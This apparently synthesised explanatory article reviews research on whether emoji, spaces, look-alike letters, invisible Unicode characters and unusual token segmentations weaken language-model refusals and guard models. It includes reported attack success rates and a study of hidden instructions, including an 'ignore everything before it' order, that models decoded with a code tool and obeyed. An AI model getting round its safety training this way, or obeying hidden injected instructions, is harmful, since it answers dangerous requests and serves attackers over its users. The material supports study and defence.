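# Whether emoji-style attacks on language models extend to other Unicode characters, byte encodings and markup

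## How text is stored as bytes and cut into tokens

Emoji-style attacks on language models change a text so that people can still read it but software splits it up differently before a model processes it. The name comes from *Emoji Attack* (Wei, Liu and Erichson, 2025), which tested ten language models as safety judges. Four of them were guard models, which are built to classify another model's input or output as safe or unsafe. Inserting emoji inside words reduced the average share of harmful replies that the judges flagged from 62.4% to 50.4%.

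Emoji are a very small share of the characters that a text can contain. Whether accented letters, other scripts, invisible characters, unusual bytes or markup can do similar damage depends partly on two steps that happen before the model runs. A computer stores the text as bytes, and a program called the tokeniser then cuts it into pieces called tokens. Each token comes from a fixed list and has a number, and the model receives only these numbers. *Byte BPE Tokenization as an Inverse string Homomorphism* (Geng, Gambhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Hello", which is token 15496 in GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. Most tokens stand for pieces of ordinary text, but a few control tokens mark structure, such as the start of a user's turn in a chat.

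### Code points and UTF-8

The Unicode standard assigns every character a number, called its code point. By convention, a code point is written as "U+" followed by the number in hexadecimal (base 16, with the digits 0 to 9 and A to F), so capital A is U+0041. Version 18.0 of the standard, which the Unicode Consortium (2026) released in September 2026, contains 172,808 characters.

A code point is a number, and software needs a rule for storing it as bytes. A byte has eight bits and can take 256 values, far too few to give each character its own byte. UTF-8, the usual rule, therefore uses one to four bytes per character, with larger code points taking more bytes. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) cites a count in which 98.5% of websites use UTF-8. The internet standard for the encoding, *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003), defines four patterns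 of bytes, one for each length. In the table, each x stands for one bit of the code point, and each stored byte appears as two hexadecimal digits.

| Code points | Byte pattern | Free bits | Example | Stored bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U+0000 to U+007F | 0xxxxxxx | 7 | A (U+0041) | 41 |
| U+0080 to U+07FF | 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx | 11 | é (U+00E9) | C3 A9 |
| U+0800 to U+FFFF | 1110xxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx | 16 | अ (U+0905) | E0 A4 85 |
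| U+10000 to U+10FFFF | 11110xxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx | 21 | 🙂 (U+1F642) | F0 9F 99 82 |

The code point for the letter A is 1000001 in binary. These seven digits fill the seven free bits of the first pattern, giving the byte 01000001, or 41 in hexadecimal.

The code point for é is 11101001 in binary. It has eight bits, too many for the first pattern, so it goes into the second, which has room for eleven. Padding with zeros on the left gives 00011101001. The first five bits (00011) go into the first byte and the other six (101001) into the second, giving 11000011 10101001, or C3 A9 in hexadecimal.

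The letter अ, from the Devanagari script used for Hindi and Sanskrit, is encoded the same way with sixteen bits. They divide into 0000, 100100 and 000101, giving the three bytes E0 A4 85. The smiling face needs the last pattern, with its twenty-one bits divided into 000, 011111, 011001 and 000010, giving the four bytes F0 9F 99 82.

In UTF-8, the first byte of a character shows how many bytes follow. Every later byte begins with the bits 10, so a program that starts reading in the middle of a text can find the next character boundary. A byte from 00 to 7F always stands for one of the 128 ASCII characters (letters, digits, punctuation marks and control codes) and is never part of a multi-byte character.

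UTF-8 stores every character outside ASCII in two, three or four bytes, and these are called multi-byte characters. ASCII accounts for at most 128 of Unicode's 172,808 characters, so nearly all of Unicode is multi-byte, including é, the Greek and Cyrillic alphabets, Chinese, Arabic, curly quotation marks and the zero-width space that some web pages use to allow a line break. Of the 13,007 characters that the Unicode Consortium added in version 18.0, nine are emoji. Emoji have no byte pattern of their own. Most take four bytes, but so does the rare Chinese character for a tree stump, U+233B4, which Yergeau encodes as F0 A3 8E B4. The heart at U+2764, a common emoji, takes three. If emoji do mislead models more than other characters, the cause must be the list of tokens or what a model learned about emoji during training, rather than the byte encoding.

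### Byte-pair encoding by hand

Most current tokenisers split text into pieces larger than a single byte or letter, because such small pieces would make the sequences very long. They find the larger pieces with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds the token list by repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair of tokens.

As a toy example, suppose that the training text contains only "tea" six times, "team" four times, "steam" three times and "seat" twice. A real tokeniser learns from far more text. At the start, each letter is a token. The pair e+a is the most common, occurring in all four words for a total of 6 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 15 times, followed by t+e with 13 and a+m with 7. The method therefore merges e and a into the new token "ea", rewrites the words with it, and counts the pairs again.

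| Round | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + a | 15 | ea |
| 2 | t + ea | 13 | tea |
| 3 | tea + m | 7 | team |
| 4 | s + team | 3 | steam |

If training stops there, the list holds nine tokens: the letters a, e, m, s and t, and the four merged pieces. The tokeniser also keeps the merges, in the order it learned them.

The tokeniser cuts up a new text by splitting it into its smallest units and applying the merges in order of priority until none fits, with no further counting. The word "steam" goes from s·t·e·a·m to s·t·ea·m, then s·tea·m, then s·team, and ends as one token. The word "seat" stops at s·ea·t, because the list has no merge that joins "ea" to a following t or a preceding s. The way a string has been cut, such as s·ea·t, is called its segmentation.

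The tokens depend on the order of the merges as well as their content. Geng and colleagues show this with the string "aaabb" and the merges a+a, aa+a, a+b and b+b. In that order the result is aaa·bb, but swapping the second and third merges gives aa·ab·b. Even with a fixed merge list, a string can have several possible segmentations. GPT-2's list contains "a", "aa", "aaa" and "aaaa", so eight token sequences spell "aaaa", and the tokeniser always returns the one with a single token. The other seven look the same to a person when decoded, but the model receives different numbers for each.

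Real token lists work like the toy one but are longer. GPT-2's has 50,257 tokens. *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (Berglund and van der Merwe, 2023) compares how GPT-2's tokeniser cuts two phrases with similar meanings. Every word in "taking a ride on a boat" is common enough to be a single token. In "partaking in a nautical excursion aboard a vessel", the tokeniser cuts "aboard" into ab·oard and "vessel" into ves·sel.

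Language models routinely process words that are split into pieces, and Berglund and van der Merwe list robustness to misspellings among the advantages of the method. "Vessel" is split into the same two pieces nearly every time it appears in the same surroundings, so the model has had many chances to learn what the pair means. It has had fewer chances to learn the meaning of a segmentation that ordinary text seldom produces.

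### What one foreign character does to the merges

A merge joins two tokens only if they are adjacent, so inserting a smiling face emoji into the example word "steam" prevents every merge across that point.

| Position of the emoji | Merges that still apply | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| after s | e+a, t+ea, tea+m | s · 🙂 · team |
| after t | e+a | s · t · 🙂 · ea · m |
| after e | none | s · t · e · 🙂 · a · m |
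| after a | e+a, t+ea | s · tea · 🙂 · m |

Each merge after the first uses the token made by the previous one. Separating e from a prevents the first merge and therefore the other three, so the word stays split into single letters. An emoji after the s prevents only the last merge. How much of the word breaks up therefore depends on where the inserted character lands, although a person reads "steam" in all four cases.

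Nothing in this toy depends on the character being an emoji. A Greek letter, a hyphen or a digit would block the same merges. Nor does it have to be a multi-byte character, and the humble space is in one respect stronger than any of them. Most tokenisers cut the text at spaces before they look up a single merge, a step known as pre-tokenisation. Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, chose spaces for their experiments for this reason: a space inside a word is sure to force a cut there, while every original letter stays in place. (Pre-tokenisation at spaces does much less for Thai, Chinese and Japanese, which people write without spaces between words.)

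With other characters, the result is harder to predict in a real tokeniser than in the toy example. A merge list learned from billions of words includes merges for hyphens, accented letters and many emoji, so the inserted character may merge with a neighbour. The model then receives numbers for pieces of the old word, the new character, and sometimes a token that combines the two.

### Characters that are missing from the list

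The tables above rely on a token for a smiling face, which the toy list does not have. Every tokeniser needs a policy for input that its list does not cover. Firestone and colleagues distinguish three: the tokeniser can fail, drop the uncovered part, or replace it with something else. The main tokenisation methods handle such input quite differently, so an inserted emoji has different consequences under each.

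WordPiece, the method in Google's 2018 BERT models, is trained much like BPE but cuts text differently. It takes the longest piece on its list that matches the start of the word, then the longest that matches what remains, until the word ends. If nothing matches, the tokeniser replaces the whole word with a single "unknown" token. One emoji missing from the list can therefore remove a whole word, and the model cannot recover the word from that token. BPE would keep all the word's letters in the input, though in smaller pieces.

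Unigram tokenisers give each token a weight, in effect a probability, instead of keeping ordered merges as BPE does. They pick the segmentation whose weights have the largest product. Suppose a toy vocabulary gives "steam" the weight 0.01, "team" 0.02 and "s" 0.05. The word stays whole because the single token scores 0.01, while s·team scores 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. An emoji after the e does the same damage as in BPE, because it breaks up both "steam" and "team" and leaves only the single letters in the toy vocabulary.

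Byte-level BPE avoids the problem of missing characters by starting with the 256 possible byte values as tokens and learning merges over bytes instead of characters. Any UTF-8 text is a string of bytes, so the tokeniser can always encode it, even if it contains characters that did not exist when the tokeniser was built. For example, the lighthouse emoji, U+1F6D9, entered Unicode in September 2026. A byte-level tokeniser from 2024 has no merge for the whole emoji, but it can still represent its four bytes, F0 9F 9B 99. Because merges work on bytes, a token may hold only part of a character. GPT-2's tokeniser, for instance, splits the three bytes of the Chinese 你 ("you") after the second.

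Byte fallback is a compromise in which the token list contains whole characters and strings of characters, plus a token for each single byte, which the tokeniser uses only when a character is missing from the list. Firestone and colleagues illustrate it with an Old Church Slavonic word containing the "multiocular o", a letter that survives in one fifteenth-century manuscript. The tokeniser of Google's Gemma 3 models has ordinary tokens for the rest of the word and represents the multiocular o with three byte tokens, EA, 99 and AE.

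Both designs are widely used. Firestone and colleagues classify the tokenisers of OpenAI's models since GPT-2, Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama 3 as byte-level, and those of Llama 1 and 2, Mistral and the first three generations of Gemma as using byte fallback. The literature is not always consistent. Li and colleagues list Llama 3.1 as using SentencePiece, the software library behind Llama 2's tokeniser, although Meta switched to a token list derived from OpenAI's software with Llama 3.

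Neither design loses text to an "unknown" token. A common emoji can be a single token, but a rare one can take up to four, and the model may have seldom seen those tokens in that combination. It is an open question which design handles strange input better. Firestone and colleagues know of no experiment that compares them directly, and each of the models they classify has only been tested with one tokeniser. When two families of models respond differently to the same character, the cause could therefore be the tokeniser or the training, and comparing finished models cannot show which.

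### Normalisation

Some characters can be stored in more than one way. An é can be the single code point U+00E9, or a plain e followed by U+0301, an accent that attaches to the letter before it. The two look the same on screen, but the first is stored as the bytes C3 A9 and the second as 65 CC 81, and a tokeniser that works directly on the text cuts them differently. Yergeau warned in 2003 that such pairs could cause security problems wherever a program matches or searches strings.

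Normalisation is the usual remedy. It means rewriting text so that equivalent characters get a single stored form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four such forms, of which two, NFC and NFKC, join letters and accents back together where they can. Both work in three steps:

1. Take every character apart into its components, so that é becomes e plus an accent.
2. Where a letter carries several accents or other marks, put these into a fixed order.
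3. Recombine letters and marks into single characters wherever the standard provides one.

NFC and NFKC differ in their first step, which takes characters apart. NFC does this only where the result is canonically equivalent, meaning the same in every respect that matters. It turns e plus an accent into é, and the ohm symbol into the Greek capital omega. NFKC also removes differences that the standard regards as matters of presentation. It replaces the single-character ligature "ﬁ" with a plain f and a plain i, and a superscript 5 with an ordinary 5. This can change the meaning of a text, for example by turning 2⁵ into 25, so the Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text.

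Neither NFC nor NFKC replaces one character with another just because they look alike. The Cyrillic letter а (U+0430, stored as D0 B0) looks just like the Latin a (U+0061, stored as 61) in most fonts, but both forms leave it unchanged. In the toy word "steam", a Cyrillic а in place of the Latin one blocks the merge e+a and all the merges after it, just as an emoji after the e does. Firestone and colleagues note that, with any tokeniser, two strings that look identical but differ in their code points cannot consist of the same tokens.

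Software that assembles a prompt from parts can produce text that is not normalised, even if each part is. If one part ends in the letter a and the next begins with a circumflex accent that attaches to the preceding letter, the joined text contains a pair that NFC would merge into â.

### The kinds of unusual character

Four groups of characters come up repeatedly in work on these attacks, and all of them have ordinary uses.

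- **Invisible characters** are code points that the text stores but the screen usually does not show, such as the zero-width space (U+200B) or the variation selectors, which choose between two ways of drawing the character before them.
- **Look-alike characters** resemble another character on screen but have a different code point, like the Cyrillic а.
- **Combining characters**, among them the accent U+0301, attach to the character before them, and several can pile up on one letter.
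- **Direction-changing characters** switch the display between left-to-right and right-to-left, which Arabic and Hebrew need when they share a line with English, and they can make the order on screen differ from the stored order that a tokeniser works through.

With version 18.0, the Unicode Consortium recommended that software make improper uses of variation selectors visible, because research had shown that invisible sequences of them could be used to attack AI applications. Deleting every invisible character isn't a simple fix, because the zero-width joiner, which is also invisible, is regularly used in Indic scripts and in emoji built from several parts.

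### Three explanations

The literature suggests three explanations for why any of these characters might change what a model does. Researchers seldom argue with one another by name, so the three views are a reconstruction from what their papers claim.

One view is that the attacks work by breaking up words, whichever character is used. Li and colleagues argue that BPE cuts the key words of a request into pieces that were absent from the model's refusal training. Another view is that the effect depends on what a particular model has learned about a particular character. This would fit the finding in Graves's *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) that models from OpenAI and Anthropic respond to different invisible characters, which Graves attributes to tokeniser design and training data. A third view is that the fault lies between programs, when one checks a text and the next reads the same bytes differently.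 The Unicode Consortium's *Corrigendum #1* (2000) described this pattern in conventional software.

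## The view that any character which breaks up a word has the same effect

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it taken from the web and full of typing errors and odd spacing. Safety training, a later and much smaller stage, uses example conversations to teach the model which requests to refuse. The people and programs that write these examples mostly use clean prose, so the name of a dangerous substance appears as the same few tokens nearly every time.

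On this view, a model that has read plenty of messy text can often work out what a broken word means, but it has learned to refuse only when the word appears as its usual tokens. Any character that splits the word into unusual tokens would then weaken the refusal, and the emoji that misled safety judges would have no special role.

Li and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. In a July 2026 study, they test the steps of the argument separately on five families of open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

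### A score for the first word of the reply

Refusals and helpful answers tend to open differently. Before a model produces a token, it gives every token on its list a raw score, and a higher score makes the token more likely. Li and colleagues compare these scores at the start of the reply. They take the best score among six openings typical of a refusal, such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", and subtract the best score among four typical of compliance ("Sure", "Okay", "Here" and "Step"):

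gap = highest score of a refusing first token − highest score of a complying first token

A positive gap means that the model leans towards refusing. In this invented example, a space has broken up the key word of a harmful request:

| First token | Kind | Score, word intact | Score, word broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | refusing | 14.0 | 9.0 |
| No | refusing | 12.1 | 8.4 |
| Here | complying | 10.5 | 11.0 |
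| Sure | complying | 9.2 | 10.3 |
| Gap | | +3.5 | −2.0 |

A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score, so "Sorry" is about 33 times as likely as "Here" when the word is intact (e^3.5 ≈ 33). Breaking the word makes "Here" about seven times as likely as "Sorry".

The gap concerns a single token, and a model can open with "Sure" and still say nothing harmful. To test how well the gap predicts behaviour, Li and colleagues compared it with the full replies of four models to 100 harmful requests each. A randomly chosen refused request had a larger gap than a randomly chosen answered one 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The gap was a much better predictor for Llama-3.1-8B (98%) than for Qwen-2.5-7B (66%).

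### Spaces inside words

The main experiment used 50 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Software inserted spaces inside words at the positions that lowered the gap the most. For four of the models, Google's Gemini then judged whether the replies with a flipped gap were harmful.

| Model | Positive gap at first (of 50) | Gap turned negative | Reply at least partly harmful |
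|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 49 | 42 (86%) | 12 of 41 (29%) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 49 | 41 (84%) | not judged |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41 | 41 (100%) | 16 of 41 (39%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 39 (80%) | 22 of 39 (56%) |
| Mistral-7B | 50 | 46 (92%) | 30 of 46 (65%) |

Each model's first-token refusal flipped on 80 to 100% of the requests it had leaned towards refusing. Gemini judged 167 of the flipped replies and rated 48% as harmful, with 18% answering the request in full and 30% in part. The other 52% began like an answer but then avoided harm. Overall, the four judged models gave an at least partly harmful reply to 42% of the requests they had first leaned towards refusing, and a fully harmful reply to 16%.

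The attacker had an advantage in these tests, because the software could read the model's internal scores. Spaces in random positions flipped only 29% of the gaps on Qwen-3-4B, against 86% for the chosen positions. Other random changes to the same model's input flipped more, with 88% for scrambling letters, 65% for swapping letters for digits and 41% for random capitals. Li and colleagues attribute this order to how reliably each change splits the important words. A random space often falls on an existing boundary between tokens, where it doesn't split anything.

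### Breaks in key words and in neutral words

Li and colleagues also made about 520,000 single-letter substitutions throughout the prompts on four models. Every substitution changed the tokens, but only 13 to 25% moved the gap by more than one point. Those fell mostly on words that Gemini had labelled as safety-related without seeing the gaps. Changing the tokens is therefore not enough by itself, and the view has to be narrowed to characters that break up *key* words.

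Even that distinction may be too sharp. Depending on the model, 35 to 63% of letter positions had at least one substitution that moved the gap by more than a point, so sensitive positions are more common than the 13 to 25% figure suggests. Replacing a letter also misspells the word, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the tokens.

In a further test on six models, Li and colleagues altered one word per prompt and allowed up to 200 tries. On Llama-3.1-8B, altering a safety-related word avoided a standard refusal on 41% of prompts, compared with 13% for a neutral word. The rate was higher for safety-related words on every model, by 16 to 28 percentage points. When Gemini judged the content of the replies, altering safety-related words was more effective on only four of the six models. Altering a neutral word still avoided a refusal on 58% of prompts for Mistral-7B and 66%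 for Gemma-3-4B, much higher rates than expected if refusal depended only on recognising the dangerous word.

### Inside the model

A model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the result. Li and colleagues estimated how much each layer contributes to the gap and found that most push towards compliance, but a few in the last 30% of the stack push towards refusal and outweigh the rest.

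To find where in the model a broken word has its effect, the researchers ran the broken prompt, replaced the model's internal state after a given layer with the state from the clean prompt, and measured how much of the gap in refusal score this closed. The most effective layer was the last one on Gemma-3-4B, but it was number 19 of 36 on Qwen-3-4B, 14 of 32 on Llama-3.1-8B and 9 of 32 on Mistral-7B, all well before the final 30% of layers. The refusal score seems to form late, from information that is already damaged by the time it reaches the middle layers. The test used only 20 prompts per model, and its margins of error, around 20 percentage points, were too wide to settle which single layer matters most.

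### Whether the model still understands the word

The argument depends on models understanding broken words, because they would be unlikely to give harmful answers if they didn't. Li and colleagues showed five models 20 broken safety-related words and asked what each referred to. Gemma-3-4B correctly identified 30%, Qwen-3-4B 35%, Mistral-7B 40%, Llama-3.1-8B 45% and Qwen-2.5-7B 60%.

Of the four models whose replies Gemini judged, the two that recovered more words also gave harmful replies more often (65% and 56% of flipped replies, against 39% and 29%). Four models are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern is what we would expect if harmful answers depend on understanding the request. It also suggests a less alarming explanation for some of the flips, which is that the model didn't refuse because it couldn't tell what the request was about.

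Reasoning before answering helped some models. When Qwen-3-4B could write out its reasoning first, it gave harmful answers to 1.5% of 200 requests, down from 5.5%. It often wrote the intact word in its reasoning before refusing. An instruction to analyse the request before answering raised Mistral-7B's refusal rate on 50 altered prompts from 36% to 62%, but did not improve Llama-3.1-8B's.

### The search for broken text in training data

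The explanation holds only if safety training did not cover broken words. Li and colleagues scanned 30,000 examples from three public datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and BeaverTails) for digits in place of letters, spaces inside words and mixed capitals. They found no deliberately broken text.

The scan might have found nothing because its detectors missed altered text, so Li and colleagues also tested it on text they had broken up themselves. It caught all the digit substitutions and 99% of the mixed capitals. It also caught every prompt with ten inserted spaces, but only 53% of those with six and 30% of those with three. They argue that the random attacks that flip the gap use ten or more spaces. However, their own example of the optimised attack takes the gap from +23 to −5 with eight.

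None of the three detectors detects unusual Unicode characters, so the scan does not show whether the data contain emoji inside words, look-alike letters or invisible characters. The scan used public sets as a stand-in because the companies that made the five models do not publish their safety data.

### The rival explanation from rare tokens

The effect may come mainly from pre-training rather than safety training. The pieces of a broken word rarely appear together, so a model may have learned only weak associations for that combination. Any behaviour that depends on the word, including refusal, would then suffer.

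Li and colleagues answer this with models that have had no safety training. They measured the average gap on the same 50 harmful requests before and after tuning:

| Model | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +1.6 | +13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.8 | +15.7 |
| Mistral-7B | +2.6 | +9.0 |

Pre-training leaves only a slight tendency towards refusal, and tuning makes it 3.5 to 9 times as large. Li and colleagues conclude that weak associations from pre-training do not drive the attacks.

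The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. The comparison appears to use unbroken prompts, so it shows that the refusal comes from tuning but not why breaking up a word avoids it. Tuning could teach a model to refuse based on a word's meaning, and a rare sequence of tokens could convey that meaning too weakly to trigger the refusal. Both explanations would then be partly right. Training a model to refuse requests with broken-up words is a more direct test, and in Li and colleagues' attempts it often made models refuse harmless requests too.

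### The same text with different tokens

Adding a space or changing a letter alters the text as well as the tokens. A cleaner test changes only how the text is split into tokens. Llama 3's tokeniser splits "penguin" into p·enguin, but its vocabulary also allows peng·uin. A researcher who can feed token IDs directly to the model can use either split.

In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) tested unusual segmentations on small versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. They measured a segmentation's distance from the usual one by counting the tokens it introduces, so peng·uin is at distance two. On 15 ordinary multiple-choice questions, accuracy declined gradually with distance, so segmentations near the usual one kept most of their meaning. With one harmful request, random segmentations drew more compliant replies than the usual one. On Llama 3, compliance rose with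 distance and then fell, presumably because the more distant segmentations also lost more of their meaning.

They then chose segmentations to make compliance more likely and tested them on three sets of harmful requests. An automatic grader scored each reply from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (a full answer). The average scores for the usual and the chosen segmentation were:

| Model | AdvBench | Malicious | Masterkey |
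|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.02 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.52 | 0.27 → 0.45 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.02 → 0.15 | 0.04 → 0.10 | 0.22 → 0.29 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.23 → 0.37 |

All nine scores rose even though no characters had changed. This is the best evidence for the view, because it shows that the effect does not require anything particular to emoji, spaces or misspellings. The size of the effect varied a good deal between models. The same method also led two guard models to pass more harmful requests.

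Geh and colleagues explain the result much as Li and colleagues do. Pre-training is so large that the model learns to link a text's meaning to many of its segmentations, whereas safety training is small and centred on the usual one. The method is limited as a practical attack because it needs direct access to tokens, and a service that accepts only text will segment that text in the usual way. An attacker there has to add or change a character to get an unusual segmentation.

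Unusual segmentations can get around other later training besides safety training. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) reports that segmenting the same prompt differently can bypass both *knowledge editing*, which changes a fact that a model has learned, and *unlearning*, which tries to remove one. In its tests, a measure based on the model's internal representations was better than the number of changed tokens at predicting which segmentations would still lead the model to the same fact. This suggests that breaks changing the same number of tokens can have quite different effects.

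### Ordinary questions

If unfamiliar segmentations weakened everything a model does, their effect on refusal would not need a separate explanation. Researchers have tested whether they weaken performance on ordinary tasks, and the results differ by model and language.

The problem was known before 2025. In *Tokenization Matters! Degrading Large Language Models through Challenging Their Tokenization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote questions that tokenisers would split in the wrong place, for instance by omitting a space so that letters from two words joined up. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, got 64% of a 14-question English set and 32% of a 231-question Chinese set wrong. Size made a difference even then. Qwen1.5-72B made about half as many errors on the Chinese set as Qwen-7B, which has the same Chinese vocabulary. Wang and colleagues found that both models had received the same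 faulty segmentation on the questions that only the larger one answered correctly.

In English, later models were fairly robust to unusual segmentation. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models 20 standard tests with the text segmented at random. On average, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%. With every character as a separate token, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. Unusual segmentation could even help. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the digits were grouped in threes from the right, as people write them, instead of from the left.

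When Zheng and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to repeat words with unusual segmentations, it got 92% right, and the untuned version got 91%. Li and colleagues' recovery rates were much lower, at 30 to 60%, but they had put spaces into the words and asked for the meaning. Although both versions of Llama repeated the words well, neither could reliably tell a correctly spelled word in unusual tokens from a real misspelling.

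Untuned models given text as single characters produced garbled replies, as though continuing misspelled text. The garbling largely disappeared after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to answer requests, even though that stage used only text segmented in the usual way.

This complicates the argument from missing data, because it means that training on clean text can carry over to broken text. Refusal may carry over less reliably than fluent answering because a model can reply fluently to almost anything, but to refuse, it must recognise that a particular request is dangerous. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the absence of broken text from safety data only partly explains why refusal often fails.

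Outside English, the losses can be larger. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested 27 languages on six tasks in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*. With random segmentations, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 23.8% of its normal performance, Qwen3-8B 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B 9.9%. Unusual segmentations are normally longer, so they repeated one test with segmentations within 5% of the usual length. Most of the loss remained, which suggests that the changed boundaries caused it. English was among the more stable languages, and languages that the tokeniser already cuts into many pieces tended to lose more.

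Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, come closest to a controlled test of the missing-data argument, though on word puzzles rather than refusals. They tuned the same one-billion-parameter Llama model on the same puzzles, with either the usual segmentation or varied ones. The model tuned on the usual segmentation solved 94% of the puzzles, but its accuracy fell by 29.8 percentage points on random segmentations and to 6.1% on segmentations chosen to mislead it. The model tuned on varied segmentations solved 69.6% of the puzzles with misleading segmentations. At least on this task, tuning on a narrow range of segmentations was enough to make the model fragile.

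Segmentation can also cause errors in a model's own output. In *Say Anything but This* (2026), models asked to replace a word sometimes produced the same word in different tokens, so a reader would see no replacement.

### How far the results reach

Li and colleagues tested mostly models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The only larger one, Qwen-2.5-72B, was used in the experiment on altered words. In that experiment, altering a safety-related word avoided a standard refusal on 30% of prompts, compared with 12% for a neutral word, but the advantage disappeared when Gemini judged the replies for harm. Larger models also handled unusual segmentations better in ordinary tasks. In Ghosh and Jyothi's multilingual mathematics test, the loss shrank from 21% for Qwen3-4B to 16% for Qwen3-14B. The flip rates of 80 to 100% may not apply to the much stronger models now in use.

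The safety experiments were also only in English, and Li and colleagues took all their harmful requests from HarmBench. They used AI judges without checking their verdicts against human ratings. For one set of replies, the judges' estimates of the harmful share differed by up to 18 percentage points.

The main gap in the evidence that *any* character will do is that few of these experiments compare characters. Li and colleagues worked mostly with spaces and ordinary letters, and Geh and colleagues added no characters. If the view is right, an emoji and a hyphen that split a word at the same point should weaken refusal equally. Li and colleagues compared Unicode characters with spaces only once, on a single model, and found that the Unicode characters had a weaker effect. They attribute this to the characters leaving the key words whole.

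## The view that the effect depends on what a model has learned about each character

A character inserted into a word splits the word and usually adds one or more tokens, about which the model may have learned a lot or very little. A space carries almost no meaning, a smiling-face emoji carries a good deal, and an invisible character may have appeared only rarely in the model's training data.

On this view, the effect of an inserted character depends on its meaning and on how often it appeared in the model's training data. Both vary between characters, and also between models, because companies train on different text. An experiment with emoji on one company's model would then be a poor guide to the effect of invisible characters or look-alike letters, or to results on another company's model.

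### Hidden instructions in trivia questions

The most detailed evidence for large differences between characters comes from invisible ones. In a March 2026 experiment, Graves added invisible characters to 30 harmless trivia questions. These characters carried a second instruction that told the model to reply with a different word.

The hidden text used one of two families of invisible characters. One was zero-width characters, and the other was Unicode Tags, a range that now serves mainly in the emoji for regional flags such as England's. In the zero-width version, the hidden text sat between two words, so it did not break up either of them. Graves also varied how much help the model received:

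- no hint at all
- a hint that certain characters in the question hid an instruction
- full rules for reading the instruction
- full rules, with the hidden instruction reworded as an order to ignore everything before it

This made eight versions of each question, plus a control with nothing hidden, for 270 cases in all. Graves ran each case at least three times on five models, with and without a tool for running Python code, and collected 8,308 outputs. A program counted a reply as compliant only if it contained the hidden answer and not the visible one.

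In the table, the two columns on the tool combine both families of characters, and the two columns on the families combine runs with and without the tool.

| Model | Without tool | With tool | Zero-width characters | Unicode Tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
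| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |

Without the tool, no model complied more than 16.9% of the time. With it, compliance rates ranged from 1.6% to 71.2%, because the models could write a short program to decode the invisible characters.

GPT-5.2 followed 20.6% of the instructions in zero-width characters and 0.1% of those in Tags. It almost never complied without the tool, so its rate for zero-width characters with the tool must have been about 41%. Claude Opus 4 showed the opposite pattern, following 18.2% of the instructions in zero-width characters and 43.3% of those in Tags. Testing GPT-5.2 on Tags alone would have wrongly suggested that it was immune to invisible instructions.

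Graves describes the pattern as a difference between companies, but the evidence comes mainly from three models. Sonnet 4 shared Opus 4's preference for Tags, while Haiku 4.5 complied slightly more often with zero-width characters. GPT-4o-mini complied so rarely that its preference means little.

### Ability and spontaneous obedience

Models reached the highest compliance rates only with hints. With the tool and a hint, Opus 4 followed every instruction written in Tags characters, and GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of those written in zero-width characters. With the tool but no hint, compliance ranged from 0 to 11% across the models. With neither, it was at most 1.1%.

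Graves put the hints in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Someone who hides text in a web page or an email normally cannot edit the system prompt. Pointing out a hidden instruction there and explaining how to read it also comes close to asking the model to read it. The high rates with hints therefore measure whether a model *can* decode the characters, as Graves acknowledges, while the rates without hints measure how often it follows the hidden instruction unprompted. The hinted cases would be realistic mainly where an attacker also controls part of the developer's set-up, such as the description of a tool.

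The figures on ability are still relevant to what models have learned about each character, but they measure success across several steps combined. The model has to notice the characters, copy them correctly into a program, run it and act on the result. Failure at any step counts as non-compliance. A filter that removed Tags before they reached GPT-5.2 would also produce a rate near zero, and the experiment had no way to distinguish this from a failure by the model.

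The effect of the order to ignore earlier instructions is harder to determine. It appeared to lower Opus 4's compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% and raise Sonnet 4's from 43.7% to 59.6%. However, the reworded instruction always came with full decoding rules, while the figures for the plain instruction include runs without any hint, so the hints could explain some or all of Sonnet 4's increase.

The grading was also imperfect. On control questions with nothing hidden, accuracy ranged from 62% to 90%, and Haiku 4.5's fell from 82% to 62% when it had the tool. Graves attributes this drop to the word-matching program misjudging long replies, and the program may have missed some cases of compliance for the same reason.

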